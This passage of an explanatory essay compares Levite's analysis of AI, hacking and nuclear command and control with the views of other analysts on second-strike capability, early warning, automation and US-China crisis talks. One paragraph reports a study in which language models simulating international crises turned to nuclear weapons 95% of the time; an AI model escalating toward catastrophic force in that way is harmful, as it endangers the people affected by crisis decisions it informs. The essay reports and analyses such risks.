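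In 2026 the US and Chinese governments took some steps towards the kind of communication the joint report had recommended. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, without mentioning nuclear weapons.

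Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement is broader than the 2024 statement, but Bessent's reported remarks do not mention nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

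None of these steps, as announced, limits the hacking of NC3 or requires either country to review its own nuclear systems. Washington and Beijing did not need a nuclear close call to take them, but the steps also avoid most of the drawbacks that Levite expected to discourage governments.

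## How do his views compare with those of other analysts?

Analysts disagree about whether AI could take away a country's ability to retaliate, and about whether it makes warning and command systems safer. They also disagree about whether the main danger lies in the machines, the networks that connect them or the leaders who use them. Levite does not address the first question and says little about the second. He has written much more about networks and leaders, but in the context of hacking.

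### Can AI undermine second-strike capability?

The technologists Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that advanced AI could give one state complete control over its rivals. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) sees much hype in such predictions. Sam Winter-Levy, a colleague of Levite's at Carnegie, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, replied to them in a 2025 essay for Foreign Affairs, which the Bulgarian news site Fakti republished as *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*. They gave more detail in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

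On their account, a state could escape retaliation by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disabling the rival's NC3, or shooting down the missiles the rival launched in return.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar that picks up wakes. But seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Submarines are also getting quieter while the oceans get noisier, and underwater drones have little endurance. A rival could sabotage or jam sensors near its coast, play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines in defended waters close to home. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find every one.

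Missiles on trucks look easier to find. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training an algorithm. AI could shrink the area an attacker has to search and bombard. The defender can respond cheaply with nets over roads, dummy launchers and trucks that drive faster. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) adds that a launcher may have moved by the time a weapon arrives.

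To destroy a whole arsenal, an attacker would also need a very high success rate against each missile. Suppose country A, from the earlier example, has a 99% chance of destroying each of country B's 100 missiles. If the chances are independent, A has only about a 37% chance of destroying them all (0.99 to the power of 100). To raise that to 95%, A would need a success rate of about 99.95% per missile, without ever being able to rehearse the attack.

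Still, if AI raised A's success rate from 90% to 99%, the expected number of surviving missiles would fall from ten to one. Nuclear strategists have long disagreed about whether that matters, and Winter-Levy describes the dispute without taking a side. Most academics hold that even a few surviving weapons deter, because the damage would still be intolerable. US policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI tracking could be useful, and dangerous to rivals, well before it became perfect.

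Missile defence faces a similar problem of numbers. Defenders have less than 30 minutes to track and hit warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from missile-test data, which a rival can falsify. Decoys are also often much cheaper than interceptors.

Attacks on NC3 come closest to Levite's subject. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where better tracking makes no difference, and British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister in case London is destroyed. Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to affect NC3, and the hardest to assess. He expects attackers to be cautious, because they would need lasting access to a rival's network and the rival might discover them. Levite worries about that discovery but expects states to take the risk, and most teams in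 the 580-player wargame behaved more as Levite expects.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani make one large exception to their optimism. If AI research became fully automated, capabilities might improve faster than rivals could respond. Rivals would find a sudden advance in processing intelligence especially hard to notice, because it would require no visible construction. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) gives this danger more weight and argues that a large AI lead could undo mutual deterrence. Full automation looks less remote than it did in 2025, since leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research, as Kimball (2026) notes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. Even after such an advance, a national leader would have to stake the country's survival on an untested attack.

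Fear of being tracked could do harm even if tracking never worked well enough for a first strike. Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that a state that loses faith in its ability to retaliate has more reason to strike first. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, adds in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that such a state might build more weapons. In their risk assessment, Su and colleagues expect that fear of falling behind could push states towards launch on warning or further automation of their forces.

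Winter-Levy and Lalwani fear that worried states would let launcher crews fire on their own authority, so the countermeasures they expect to preserve deterrence can also make accidents more likely. Levite and his co-authors traced the same reaction to fear of hackers. Their reasoning extends easily to AI tracking, although they never applied it that way.

### Does AI in warning and command help or harm?

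The joint report warns about adding AI "without great care", which leaves room for careful use, but it doesn't mention any benefits. By contrast, Depp and Scharre, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), think AI could improve early warning and make retaliatory forces more resilient, provided that people keep exercising judgement. Their main example of such judgement is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose screen reported several American missiles in 1983. He judged it a malfunction because the number was suspiciously small and ground radars had not picked them up. An AI might have lacked the context to doubt the alert.

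Putting a human in charge does not solve the problem if that person simply trusts the machine. In 2003, American Patriot air defence units shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq, with humans in the loop both times. The wording of an AI's report can also mislead. Depp and Scharre point out that an AI trained to spot missiles being fuelled might report "preparing to launch" instead of "fueling", and that an analyst could react very differently as a result.

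They ask whether the United States should require two independent AI systems, trained on different data, to agree before anyone relies on them. An example from Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, shows the limits of this safeguard. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, and it reported a Soviet attack. Lin thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have made the same mistake, because a realistic tape imitates every sensor. If two systems each give a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong together about once in a million checks. But if the same tape feeds both, their errors are related, and their agreement is not evidence of a real attack.

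Training data is another problem because, as Su and colleagues point out, there are few real nuclear crises to learn from. Horowitz expects engineers to rely on simulated attacks. Su and colleagues also cite Lu Chuanying, one of Levite's co-authors on the joint report, who wrote in January 2025 that opaque AI in nuclear control systems complicates decisions and adds to doubts about the system in an emergency. Lu's work, rather than Levite's, therefore continues the joint report's point about complexity in the age of large language models.

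Horowitz has more faith in military caution. He argues that armed forces want their systems to work and leaders want to keep control of escalation, so it is unclear why they would fully automate early warning. Faster detection could also give a president more time to think. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after disappointments, even as it improves, until eventually their trust matches its performance. Too little trust creates nuclear risks of its own, because a wary military may reject software that would have exposed a false alarm. Levite and his co-authors don't consider this risk of refusing AI.

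Lin avoids a general verdict. His five principles are:

- Humans remain the most important part of nuclear command, and their role should be meaningful.
- The risks of AI depend on a country's whole nuclear posture.
- Agreements to limit AI in nuclear forces are unlikely, because nobody could verify them.
- Each country can limit the risks from its own AI.
- In some uses, AI can strengthen human control, for example by helping to screen the people who have access to nuclear weapons.

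For the fourth principle, he gives six criteria for a safer use of AI: the stakes are low, companies do something similar, people have time to check the output, they can compare it with a known correct answer, the rest of the system can run without the AI, and some safeguard exists against the worst failure. Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out meets most of these criteria, while software that judges whether an attack is under way, with minutes to decide, fails several.

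The second principle covers something that the joint report's single sentence on AI and misread signals leaves out. A false alarm is most dangerous when a country feels it must launch its missiles before they are hit. Lin notes that giving up missiles in vulnerable silos would remove that pressure, whatever software the warning system used. He takes no position on whether the United States should do so.

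Shanahan worries most about AI outside nuclear command. Intelligence analysts may use a language model to summarise reports, or image-recognition software to sort drone footage, and their conclusions may reach a president who does not know that AI shaped them. Small errors could add up along the way. This resembles the cognitive effects in Levite's 2022 article, but Shanahan's concern doesn't depend on an intruder. In September 2025, Shanahan also called current language models too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. His criticism of their brittleness will become outdated sooner than his criticism of their opacity.

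Other analysts see a use for the same models. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the US Department of War to use them to understand how crises escalate. But in a King's College London study from February 2026, language models simulating international crises turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. A model that escalates so readily could still help planners think of dangers they had missed, but it would be a poor guide to how likely those dangers are.

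Accounts also differ on how far integration has gone. Scharre and Depp revisited their argument in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) and found that nuclear uses were a lower priority at the Pentagon than intelligence analysis, planning and office work. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, as saying in March 2026 that AI is "now integral" to its mission. Both accounts can be true, because the commander was talking about analysing large amounts of data, which may happen outside the launch system. Scharre and Depp mention one nuclear use that bears directly on Levite's work, the cybersecurity of NC3. If AI could reliably find and remove intruders, it would reduce the fear behind his argument.

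### Where Horowitz and the joint report meet

Horowitz, like the joint report, argues that a state that doubts its ability to retaliate is more likely to automate dangerously. He also gives another reason states might adopt launch on warning and pre-delegation, which is that leaders may fear AI-driven conventional war will move too fast for them to decide in time.

Horowitz and the joint report differ on what shakes a state's confidence. Horowitz looks mainly at the balance of forces, so he expects North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps Russia to be more tempted by automation than the United States. In the joint report, discovering foreign software can be enough. That could happen even to a country with hundreds of safe warheads at sea, so the report's argument applies to strong states as well. It also suggests that confidence could collapse within days, while the balance of forces usually changes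 over years.

Neither argument rests on much evidence about AI itself, although the wargame teams that planned to automate are some support for both.

Horowitz also sees a difficulty for diplomacy, because the states least sure of their ability to retaliate may be the least willing to promise human control. An automatic response would let them retaliate even if they lost their leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could also make nuclear threats more effective, which may add to the appeal of automation.

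### Is the main danger the machine, the network or the leaders?

James Acton, another of Levite's colleagues at Carnegie, made the best-known argument about networks in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), which concerns conventional attacks on shared satellites and radars. The joint report applies the same reasoning to hacking in two of its four scenarios.

AI can affect nuclear deterrence even when it is not used in nuclear command. Lin imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the satellites also serve nuclear forces, their owner may see a threat to its deterrent. Kimball objects to Pentagon plans to connect conventional and nuclear command systems more closely, because an attack on one or a software error could then endanger the other. Some officers see closer connection as an advantage. In October 2024 the commander of US nuclear forces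 welcomed AI's potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities".

In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Singer (2026) puts the responsibility on leaders. He argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on nuclear war, because elected leaders trust their own judgement and would face public outrage, and authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

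Singer instead expects AI to make human decisions worse. If governments believe the winner of the AI race will take everything, they feel less secure the more they spend. Deepfakes and secret capabilities make rivals harder to judge. AI also helps steer hypersonic weapons around sensors, which could cut the time to decide from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. He would therefore regulate these weapons before worrying about machines that launch missiles.

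His argument is strongest for leaders who feel safe. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand because its leaders feared that an attack would kill them before they could respond. But by most accounts, the system would have passed launch authority to a junior officer, so even frightened leaders left the final decision to a person. Horowitz also doubts that autocrats will always keep machines out of launch decisions. A ruler who distrusts soldiers may prefer an algorithm that obeys, and may see it as a way of keeping power rather than giving it up.

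Kimball wants binding commitments and "firebreaks", including a rule that AI used for early warning must have no physical connection to launch systems. Lin instead thinks states should rely on restraint in their own programmes, because inspectors can't tell what a computer does without seeing its code, and a state that wanted to cheat could disguise it. Inspectors could more easily confirm that there is no physical connection than work out what a program does, but nuclear states are unlikely to let foreigners inspect either.

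Levite's position falls between Acton's and Singer's. In his account, shared networks create ambiguity, and frightened leaders respond to it by escalating. He assigns machines a smaller role than Shanahan or Lin does, and he writes less than Singer does about AI arms races.

### What is distinctive about Levite

Most of these analysts ask whether AI can find a submarine, recognise a false alarm or give sound advice. Levite starts with a government that has found an intruder in its network and has to guess the intruder's purpose. His argument would still hold if the AI worked perfectly, because accurate software cannot by itself reveal what a rival intends. He also gives more attention to outsiders who might set two nuclear powers against each other. The joint report is unusual in having Chinese co-authors, who accepted its wording on AI.

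Levite agrees with most of the field that a machine launching missiles on its own is not the most likely danger. Like Winter-Levy and Lalwani, Horowitz, and Su and colleagues, he expects much of the harm to come from what states do when they fear for their deterrent. He also shares Lin's view that a government can reduce some of the risk by examining its own systems, without waiting for its rivals to agree.
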